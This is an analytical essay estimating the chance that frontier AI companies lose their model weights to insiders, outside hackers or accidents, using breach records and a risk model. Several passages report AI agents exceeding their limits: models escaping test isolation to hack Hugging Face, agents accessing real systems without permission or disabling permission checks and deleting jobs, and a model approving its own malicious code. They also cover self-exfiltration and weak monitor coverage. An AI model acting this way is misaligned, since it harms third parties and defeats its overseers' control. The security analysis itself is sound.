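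Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Anthropic had given Mythos to more than 40 companies and organisations to strengthen their systems. The US government's main civilian cyber-defence agency was not among them. The NSA was scanning its own systems with Mythos, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*.

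After a model finds potential flaws, people still have to check each one and repair those that are real. SecurityWeek mentions 23,000 potential vulnerabilities that Mythos detected across 1,000 open-source projects. Defenders can also lose access to the tools. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily disabled its latest models for all customers to comply with a government order barring foreign nationals from using them. More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that other models could do similar work and that removing a good defensive tool might help America's adversaries.

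AI developers have some advantages as defenders. They can use their newest models before anyone else and can repair their own code quickly. But they also depend on other companies' software, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the developers have missed.

The net effect depends on how AI changes the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. If attempts become ten times as frequent, thefts become five times as common if better defences halve the chance of success, but half as common if they cut it to a twentieth. Nobody has measured either change for AI companies. For companies that haven't yet reached the higher security levels, it seems safer to raise the external rate, since attacks have become cheap very quickly and rebuilding a company's security takes years. There is less reason to change the insider rate, because an employee with access to the weights doesn't have to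 break in.

### What the SL5 standard would require

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed in *Security* that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3 on RAND's scale, whose top level is SL5. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft of an SL5 standard. It covers only measures that companies would have to plan years ahead, and is meant to let them reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

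The draft would put model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of that network with further restrictions:

- Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. The draft does not set a figure, which would depend on the size of the model and the threat.
- Only tested and digitally signed code could run inside an enclave, and nobody could write and run code there interactively.
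- Sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people.
- Each enclave would occupy a single site. Transfers above the data cap would have to go by encrypted drive, which brings back the risk of theft in transport.

The buildings would resemble those where governments handle their most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against radio signals and no wireless devices. Two authorised people would have to be present in the protected areas at all times. AI chips would need to hide their memory even from the computer that controls them. Current commercial chips don't fully meet the draft's requirements, and new security features take years to develop.

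These measures would lower the insider and external rates, but the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a hostile state. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at that threat. An analyst would need to add a fourth cause for such a theft, because a person is responsible in each of the other three.

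Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much all this would slow research, but some delays are easy to foresee. Researchers studying the weights directly would have to wait for someone to test and sign each new piece of code. Training one model across several sites might be infeasible, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. To limit these problems, the draft would let AI models run experiments on the wider network, outside the enclaves, with fewer checks on the code.

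In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which concerned ideas rather than weights, experts generally agreed that strict measures were very burdensome but necessary for strong security. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden. Thiergart said in *Security* that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make research prohibitively slow.

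A company might hesitate to adopt SL5 because it could slow research. Suppose the company is six months ahead of its rivals and SL5 would slow its research by 20%. It would lose 2.4 months of progress a year, while a theft would erase its whole lead. If the company cared only about its lead, it would adopt SL5 only if doing so cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. With a 5% slowdown, the threshold would be 10 points. The insider rates from secret agencies are far below either figure, so the company might well decide against SL5 unless it expected frequent outside attacks. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else if a thief misuses the model, which is a reason for governments to require such protection or help pay for it.

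## Checking the rates against security incidents at AI companies

The short security record of AI companies allows a rough check on breach rates taken from other fields. The best-known incidents since 2022 include three leaks of model weights. None of these leaks was a theft of weights that a leading developer had kept entirely on its own systems.

### Three leaks of weights

In October 2022 an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company that sells tools for generating stories and images. The company's code and the weights of its image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. This was a compromise with an external cause. NovelAI had built its image models on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thief gained much less than someone who stole a frontier model would.

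In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. If it was an approved researcher, the leak counts as an insider breach, even if the researcher applied under a false name.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. He said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. This leak also came from an insider, because the customer's staff had authorised access.

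Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their weights to outsiders before the leaks. The risk of such a leak presumably grows with the number of outside copies, so these cases are a poor guide to the risk at a company that keeps its weights on its own servers.

All three leaks became known because somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. The cases are evidence of how often people steal weights to share them, but a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to publish what it stole, so they are almost no help in estimating how often weights are stolen and kept private.

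### Stolen secrets and careless exposures

Intruders and insiders have also taken other things from AI companies. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it, and the public learned of it about 15 months later.

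The clearest insider case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described the chips and data-centre systems that Google uses to train AI models. He pasted the contents into a notes app on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered those uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. By then Ding had founded an AI company in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

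Other exposures were accidents or happened at suppliers. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database of chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, had taken the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside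 tip. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of finding out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that the contractors did not access any weights.

The same contractor platforms also had a longer lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse blocked nothing there. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. In its previous risk report, Anthropic had not treated these platforms as a risk.

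| Incident | Cause | Grade | Thing affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | External | Compromise | Weights and code |
| Google (Ding), 2022–2023 | Insider | Compromise | Trade secrets about chips and data centres |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably insider | Compromise | Weights |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | External | Compromise | Details of research |
| Mistral, 2024 | Insider, at a customer | Compromise | Weights of an older model |
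| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Accidental | Loss of control | Chat histories and keys |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | External | Compromise | OpenAI customers' contact details |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025–2026 | Accidental | Lapse | Protection against biological misuse |
| Anthropic API key, 2026 | Insider, at suppliers | Compromise | Use of an unreleased model |

The table lists far more compromises than lapses because companies rarely announce a lapse that harmed nobody. The public record therefore can't show what share of lapses lead to theft.

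Ding's case allows a rough check on the insider rates. If the leading AI companies employed an average of 10,000 people with access to secrets as valuable as those he took from 2022 to 2025, one known case in those 40,000 person-years is a rate of 25 per million person-years. At the rate of known spying among Americans with Top Secret clearance (0.9 per million), the chance of seeing at least one such case would have been 3.5%. At the 2019 rate of leak referrals (17 per million), it would have been 49%.

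The case favours the upper end of the insider range, but only weakly. With a single event, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 140 per million, which includes the rate for Top Secret holders. The estimate that 10,000 people had such access is also a guess, and if the true number were five times higher, the rate would fall to 5 per million. Ding also took documents, which are easier to copy unnoticed than several terabytes of model weights.

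### Distillation copies skills, not the file

Far more of the public argument about stolen AI concerns distillation. A developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs in three steps:

1. The developer sends the older model a large number of prompts, often through many accounts.
2. It records the answers, along with any reasoning that the older model shows.
3. It trains its own model on these pairs, adjusting the weights so that each next word of the recorded answer becomes more probable.

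After enough examples, the new model tends to answer similar prompts much as the older model would. It has picked up some of the older model's skills, but its weights are different and it may have a different architecture. It may also be much weaker on tasks the prompts didn't cover.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's main civilian cyber-defence agency) accused AI companies based in China of distilling leading American models, which means training other models on their outputs. The campaigns may have broken the American companies' terms of use and cost them a good deal, but distillation doesn't give anyone the weights.

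The difference between distillation and weight theft matters for defence as well as for counting incidents. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the new model at risky tasks such as hacking. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens at about four bytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total about 400 megabytes, while a one-terabyte weight file is 2,500 times larger. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a weight thief for months can't stop distillation, because the stolen text looks like the service's normal output.

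Anthropic instead tries to make the output less useful for training. Its models show a summary of their reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text they write between tool calls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on its own transcripts. They clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of July 2026, the defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

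Distillation gives a rival less reason to steal a model's weights. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive by comparison as it blocks distillation and checks customers more strictly, so an analyst who expects these defences to improve should consider raising the forecast rate of attempted weight theft.

### When the intruder is a model

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

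OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that they wouldn't refuse. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, blames the set-up more than the models, because the network isolation was weaker than the test assumed. Lorica adds that nobody appears to have noticed for days. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, similarly treats the incident as evidence of deep flaws in frontier developers' security.

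The news led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in another company's test environment had connected them to the internet. The office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained in a letter that the models had hacked the companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, it asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth.

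These break-ins don't fit any of the three causes neatly. They resemble accidents in that no person intended them, but the models chose targets and worked step by step to get into them, as an outside hacker would. Inside OpenAI's own network, the models were closer to insiders, because the company had given them access to some of its systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models themselves, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

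It is better to record such a break-in under the same fourth cause as a model that copies itself out, and to measure exposure in test runs or hours of operation. Calling it an accident would group it with misdirected emails, although better email habits would not prevent it. If the model were instead treated as an insider, the break-in would count toward a rate per person, even though one company may run thousands of copies of a model at once.

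The rate of incidents depends heavily on the conditions in which the models run. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models that it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, or 8%, a model acted against real targets without permission. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change. The institute's rate is almost 4,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The two counts use different definitions of an incident, but the main cause of the gap is probably that the institute's challenge gave the models a reason and an easy opportunity to act on the internet.

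The incidents are relevant to weight theft because a model might copy its own weights to an outside machine. Anthropic lists this "self-exfiltration" among eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and argues that it would probably catch the attempt. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is unconvinced because Anthropic did not notice the three break-ins until it went back and looked.

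Anthropic's monitoring figures support that doubt. Its automated monitor checked only 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models occurred. If a break-in took 100 exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently at that rate, it would have an 18% chance of checking at least one.

In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't recording this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. An agent that copied a file would have left no such sign, although it would still have had to get past the limits on outgoing data to move terabytes of weights.

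### How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and ordinary insiders. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, who said they were "not even fully" at that level. The reviews' rating is close to Thiergart's guess of May 2025, which suggests that the companies moved little up the scale in 19 months.

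Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outside reviewer may miss controls that the company keeps secret or weaknesses that only its staff can see. The true level could therefore be higher or lower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies and not to individual models. A company may guard its newest model better than the rest.

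The objection has much less force against the claim that neither company could reliably stop a state, because Anthropic had already conceded this about itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts two kinds of attacker outside the scope of its current protections:

- sophisticated insiders
- state attackers who string together zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

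The company added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Its protections are meant for cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even this narrower aim. An earlier version of its policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees and untargeted campaigns by states. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that this promise must include espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three supply Anthropic with computing power, so a rogue team at one of them might start with far better access than an ordinary competitor.

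An attacker outside the scope may still find the weights hard to steal. The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a ban on running unapproved software. These would slow a spy as well as a criminal, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate because the published version removes the caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

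Anthropic also expects security to get harder, because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies and because AI models are improving faster than defences. These are reasons not to assume, in an estimate covering several years, that today's protection will be enough later.

To turn these ratings into a yearly risk, an analyst would also need to know how often states attack AI companies, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows that.

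### What silence can show

An analyst might try to infer the rate from the absence of any known theft. Suppose that a state makes one serious attempt on each leading company every two years and that 30% of attempts succeed. The rate is then 0.15 thefts per company-year. Four companies over three years have 12 company-years of exposure, so the expected number of thefts is

12 × 0.15 = 1.8

If every theft became public, the chance of hearing of none would be exp(−1.8), or about 17%. If only one theft in five became public, the expected number of public thefts would fall to 0.36, and the chance of hearing of none would rise to about 70%.

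| Share of thefts that become public | Expected public thefts | Chance of hearing of none |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 17% |
| Half | 0.9 | 41% |
| One in five | 0.36 | 70% |
| One in 20 | 0.09 | 91% |

How much the lack of reported thefts should change an analyst's mind depends on which other rate she considers plausible. Suppose she starts out thinking that rates of 0.15 and 0.01 are equally likely. If all thefts became public, three years without a reported theft should lower her probability for the higher rate from 50% to 16%. If only one in five became public, her probability should fall only to 42%.

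With no publicly reported thefts in 12 company-years, the rule of three gives an upper 95% bound of 0.25 thefts per company-year if all thefts become public. If only one in five does, the 12 company-years count as only 2.4 and the bound rises to 1.25. Almost nobody believes the rate is that high, so in this case the lack of reported thefts adds very little to what an analyst already thought.

Nobody knows the true share, and it surely differs between thieves. Someone who wants to embarrass a company or give its model away will publish the weights, as happened with NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral. A gang that wants a ransom may threaten to publish them. A state would keep its copy secret, and the company might not notice the theft or might decide not to announce it. A lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that leakers have not been stealing from the leading companies at a high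 rate, but very poor evidence that states have not.

Recent thefts are also the least likely to have become public yet. The companies are not independent either. If one attacker used the same flaw to steal from either all four companies or none, the 12 company-years would contain only three independent years of evidence. The chance of hearing of no theft would then be 64%, even if every theft became public.

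The absence of reported thefts would be more informative if companies had to say regularly whether anyone had stolen their weights. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. Such reports would reveal only the thefts that companies had noticed. Ruling out a rate of 0.15 thefts per company per year with 95% confidence would take five years without a known theft at four independent companies if all thefts became public, and 25 years if only one in five did.

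## Calculating the chance of theft over several years

An analyst can estimate the chance that a company loses its weights within T years as 1 − exp(−λT), where λ is the sum of the yearly rates for accidents, insiders and outsiders. Some of those rates rest on a single case or a guess. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security researcher at Harvard, had the same problem when he estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism, so his model is a useful precedent.

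### A precedent from nuclear terrorism

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) bases its estimate of risk on the number of attackers and how often they try. Earlier models gave each nuclear site a fixed chance of theft, so doubling the number of sites doubled the risk. In Bunn's example, two capable terrorist groups each have a 30% chance in any year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one, which makes an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes.

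| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five obtains the material. The group then has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

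chance that an attempt ends in an attack = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

chance of an attack in one year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4%

chance of an attack in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 29%

Bunn wrote that nobody could calculate the risk reliably and that informed estimates for a decade ran from 1% to 50%. He did not claim that 29% was the true figure. His estimate of the attempt rate rested on only three to six known attempts in 15 years. For two groups, that is 10–20% per group per year, and he used 30% to allow for undetected attempts.

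Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, put the probability ten times lower because bomb material is so hard to get, but still credited the model with making the assumptions explicit. The absence of an attack since then slightly favours the lower figure. Twenty years without an attack had a 50% chance at Bunn's rate and a 93% chance at a tenth of his rate, so they should nearly double the odds that the lower figure is right rather than Bunn's.

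### Choosing the inputs

For model weights, Bunn's last two factors drop out, because a thief with enough computing power can run the stolen file at once. The yearly rate for one company is

λ = accidental rate + (people with access × insider thefts per person-year) + (serious outside attempts per year × chance that each succeeds)

The accidental rate should count only accidents that put a copy into unauthorised hands. No such accident is known at a leading company. If we count four companies over three years as 12 company-years without one, the Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 0.5/12, or about 0.04 a year. That seems high for a file of several terabytes, so it is the top of the range. The central value is 0.0125, the same as the rate for insider theft, because the records from other fields don't show which should be larger.

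The insider rate depends on how many people can reach the weights and on the rate of theft per person, which is harder to estimate. Nevo's example had 50 people with access. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of a scenario of very fast AI progress called AI 2027, assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company can interact with the weights in their daily research. Known spies with Top Secret clearances give a rate of 0.9 per million person-years, while Linwei Ding's theft from Google gives 25, with a 95% interval that reaches 140. The rate from Ding's case may be too high for weights because he took documents, which are easier to copy, but it may also be too low because it leaves out thieves whom nobody caught. Since these errors have opposite effects, the central case uses 25 without adjustment.

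Even a rate of 140 per million is not absurd. The spy rate for all cleared Americans is 0.4 per million. Multiplying that by 40, for a target as attractive as the Manhattan Project, and by 10, to account for undiscovered spies, gives 160 per million.

The frequency of outside attacks is the hardest to estimate. RAND estimates that top states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If three hostile states each ran 100 operations a year and aimed one in 200 (a guess) at one of three leading AI companies, each company would face a serious attempt every two years on average.

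RAND's feasibility scores are the best published starting point for estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's scores for six of the 38 routes.

| Route | Amateurs | Professional hackers | Crime syndicates or insiders | States, standard operation | States, top priority |
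|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These scores give the chance that an attack on an average technology company at SL1 would bring the thief closer to the weights, not the chance that the whole theft would succeed. Suppose a theft takes three steps: getting in, reaching the weights and getting the file out. If a state has a 60–80% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 22–51% chance of completing all three.

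The leading companies have better protection than RAND's hypothetical victim, so the central value is 25%, near the bottom of that range. One reason not to go much lower is that participants in panels summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many AI companies' security was still closer to that of a university or a start-up. Another is that the scores date from 2024, when RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used at least three such flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

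| Input | Low | Central | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental compromises per company-year | 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.04 | Low and central are judgement; high is from 12 company-years without a known case |
| People with access | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Nevo's example; judgement; Dean |
| Insider thefts per million person-years | 0.9 | 25 | 140 | Known Top Secret spies; the Ding case; the top of its interval |
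| Serious outside attempts per company-year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | All judgement |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 25% | 50% | Staged attacks on nuclear plants in 2025; judgement based on RAND's scores; the top of the three-step range |

The 6% comes from mock armed assaults on power plants, which have little in common with hacking. The table includes it as an example of what a well-guarded site can achieve.

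### Results for one company and for three

In the central case, the three causes contribute 0.0125, 0.0125 and 0.125, for a total of 0.15 a year. The low case totals 0.013 and the high case 0.68. The table gives the chance of at least one compromise, assuming that companies fail independently and rates stay constant.

| Case | Companies | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
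| Low | One | 1.3% | 4% | 6% |
| Low | Three | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| Central | One | 14% | 36% | 53% |
| Central | Three | 36% | 74% | 89% |
| High | One | 49% | 87% | 97% |
| High | Three | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The low and high cases set every input to one end of its range at once, so each case is less likely than any single value in it. But the lack of any announced theft doesn't rule out the high case. At 0.68 thefts per company per year, four companies would have suffered about eight thefts in three years. If one theft in five became public, there would be a 20% chance that none had been announced.

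Rates may also change. The five-year chance for one company would be 86% if the central rate rose by half each year, and 32% if it fell by a third each year. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a model copies its own weights to an outside machine. Dean put a leading model's chance of doing so successfully at under 1% in December 2026 and 30% a year later. Anyone who expects progress that fast would need to add a fourth term to the rate for self-copying.

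### When one error applies to every company

The calculation that gives 89% for three companies assumes that the rate is known. If the analyst instead thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.28 a year, and is the same for all three companies, the average rate is still 0.15.

| | One company, five years | Three companies, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 0.15 | 53% | 89% |
| Rate is 0.02 | 10% | 26% |
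| Rate is 0.28 | 75% | 98% |
| Even chance of 0.02 or 0.28 | 42% | 62% |

Uncertainty about the rate lowers both answers, but it lowers the second much more. If the rate is 0.02, all three companies are probably safe. If it is 0.28, one company alone is already likely to suffer a theft, so including the other two raises the chance only a little. An analyst who multiplies an uncertain rate by the number of companies will be too confident that a theft will happen somewhere.

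Bunn's point about attackers leads to a similar correction. A state that wants one frontier model may target only the company with the weakest security. If the three companies faced one serious attempt every two years between them, rather than one each, their combined rate would be 0.20 a year and the five-year chance of theft would be 63%, close to the 62% in the table. The weakest company would carry most of that risk. Its rivals would be safer than the table suggests, though they might still lose their lead to whoever had the stolen model.

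### Which inputs change the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time from the central case, in which one company has a 53% chance of a compromise over five years.

| Input changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental rate | 50% | 59% |
| People with access | 50% | 56% |
| Insider rate per person | 50% | 65% |
| Outside attempts | 31% | 75% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 24% | 75% |

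The two external inputs, the number of states that attack and their chance of success, matter most and have the weakest evidence. A company has little influence over how many states attack it, so working to lower their chance of success is more useful.

Halving the number of people with access, from 500 to 250, lowers the five-year chance of theft only from 53% to 51%. Reaching a higher security level could lower it much further. Dean defines the fourth level as a 95% chance of stopping a standard state operation from stealing the weights within two months. If each attempt then had a 5% chance of success, the total rate would fall to 0.05 a year and the five-year chance to 22%. Halving access as well would bring it to 20%. Cutting access has a larger relative effect once outside attacks are less likely to succeed, because insiders then account for a quarter of the total rate, up from a twelfth.

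Dean's definition has a two-month limit, but RAND describes standard state operations as lasting up to a year. A defence with a 5% chance of failing in each two-month period would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in a year, if the periods were independent, leaving the company no better off than before. Attackers may also adapt. Bunn warned that terrorists might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and a state that fails with a standard operation can make the target a top priority.

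### How other estimates compare

Dean's forecast is the most detailed one published. In it, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027, and the company doesn't reach SL5 until the end of that year. The forecast put the company at SL3 in December 2026, which is close to the ratings from security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It is too early to judge the prediction of theft.

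Dean expects far more insiders to leak than the cases above suggest. In the forecast, 0.5% of staff with access to the company's most important secrets are leaking to the other side at the end of 2024, rising to 1% (20 people out of 2,000) by the end of 2026. Dean calls the 0.5% roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, counting only its 1,000 most important employees. Most of the difference comes from this choice of denominator, which raises the project's rate from the earlier 17 spies per million person-years, based on all its workers, to about 1,700. At the higher rate, a company where 500 people had access could expect a theft almost every year from insiders alone.

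That is probably too high for weights. Picking the small group after learning who the spies were exaggerates the rate, and one of them, David Greenglass, was a machinist. An employee who passes on ideas may also be unable to remove a file of several terabytes. But the rate for weights could still be higher than 140 per million.

Dean also reports polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. That percentage is a share of votes, not a probability of theft, and people who attend such workshops presumably worry about theft more than most. In January 2025, a group of ten estimated a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected the researchers to avoid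 this.

Questions on forecasting sites are narrower. In May 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that hackers had stolen the weights of one of its private models. If companies announce one in five thefts, the central case gives only about a 6% chance that a company would suffer and announce a new theft in the remaining seven months. Late disclosure of thefts from earlier years would raise this somewhat.

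The 41% comes from a small market that uses play money. Two traders who bet against it put the chance at 18% and about 25%. One pointed out that an attack had to succeed, it had to take the weights, and the company had to say so. The same trader cited the AI 2027 forecast as a reason to expect a theft in 2027 rather than 2026, so these estimates are not independent.

In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave a 7% chance that, by the end of the year, the models behind the Hugging Face break-in would be confirmed to have also taken some of OpenAI's weights. This forecast covers only one incident, so it is of very little use for estimating the yearly rate.

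The sharpest disagreement is about top-priority attacks. In an online forum, one participant described "state-proof" security as an 80–90% chance that one of China's most important cyber operations would fail to steal the weights within two years, and thought SL5 roughly met that standard. Another, with experience in formal security work, replied that nobody could protect a file in daily use that well for two years. The second participant thought that RAND's measures didn't cover standard spying techniques and that no company would accept the isolation those measures require.

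Both sides' estimates imply a substantial risk of theft. An 80–90% chance of holding out for two years means a yearly theft rate of about 0.05 to 0.11. If the attack continued at the same strength for five years, it would have a 23–43% chance of success. The optimist's version of SL5 under constant top-priority attack is therefore only somewhat safer than the central case here, in which a company faces an ordinary state operation every two years.

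### Whether such numbers are falsely precise

One could object that the calculation's answers range from 6% to 97%, which is too wide to be informative, and that giving 53% as the central estimate makes a guess look more reliable than it is. Readers may also remember the 53% and forget where it came from. Four of the five central inputs are judgements, and the structure of the model is also a guess. Bunn noted that the choice of model usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of inputs.

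Much of this is right, and anyone who quotes the central figure should also give the range. The estimate should still be specific, even with a wide range, because a company that trains a model has already acted on some judgment of the risk, whether or not it wrote down a number. When the inputs are stated, a reader who thinks states attack once a decade can change that input and see the result.

A decision also often needs much less precision than a forecast. Suppose a theft would cost a company $10 billion and a $100 million yearly programme would halve the risk. The programme is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 2%. The central and high cases are far above that and the low case is a little below it, so the company doesn't need to know whether 14% or 49% is the better estimate. Bunn similarly argued that even a 1% chance of nuclear terrorism in a decade, at $4 trillion per attack,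 meant an expected loss of $4 billion a year.

This reply works less well for deciding the size of a budget. A review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes an analysis in which the high end of a range of estimates would justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end. The advice in that analysis was to rely on insights that are "not very sensitive to particular parameter values". By that standard, the claim that outsiders are the main danger is only moderately secure. It holds in the low, central and high cases, but combining the high insider inputs with the low external ones reverses it, giving rates of 0.14 for insiders and 0.012 for outsiders.

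### What each range means for a company's plans

If the low case is right, a company can reasonably treat theft as an unlikely accident and build the models it wants, unless a stolen copy could cause a catastrophe. In the central case, a thief may well get one of its models within five years, so before training a model the company should ask whether it could tolerate a hostile state running that model without safeguards. If not, it can leave out the dangerous ability or wait for better security. In the high case, training such a model is close to giving a copy to a foreign intelligence service, so the company should train only models it would accept a rival having.

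Waiting hurts a company in a race, but so does losing the weights. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans, says the companies' published policies involve only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. It argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer can't give safety much priority without falling behind.

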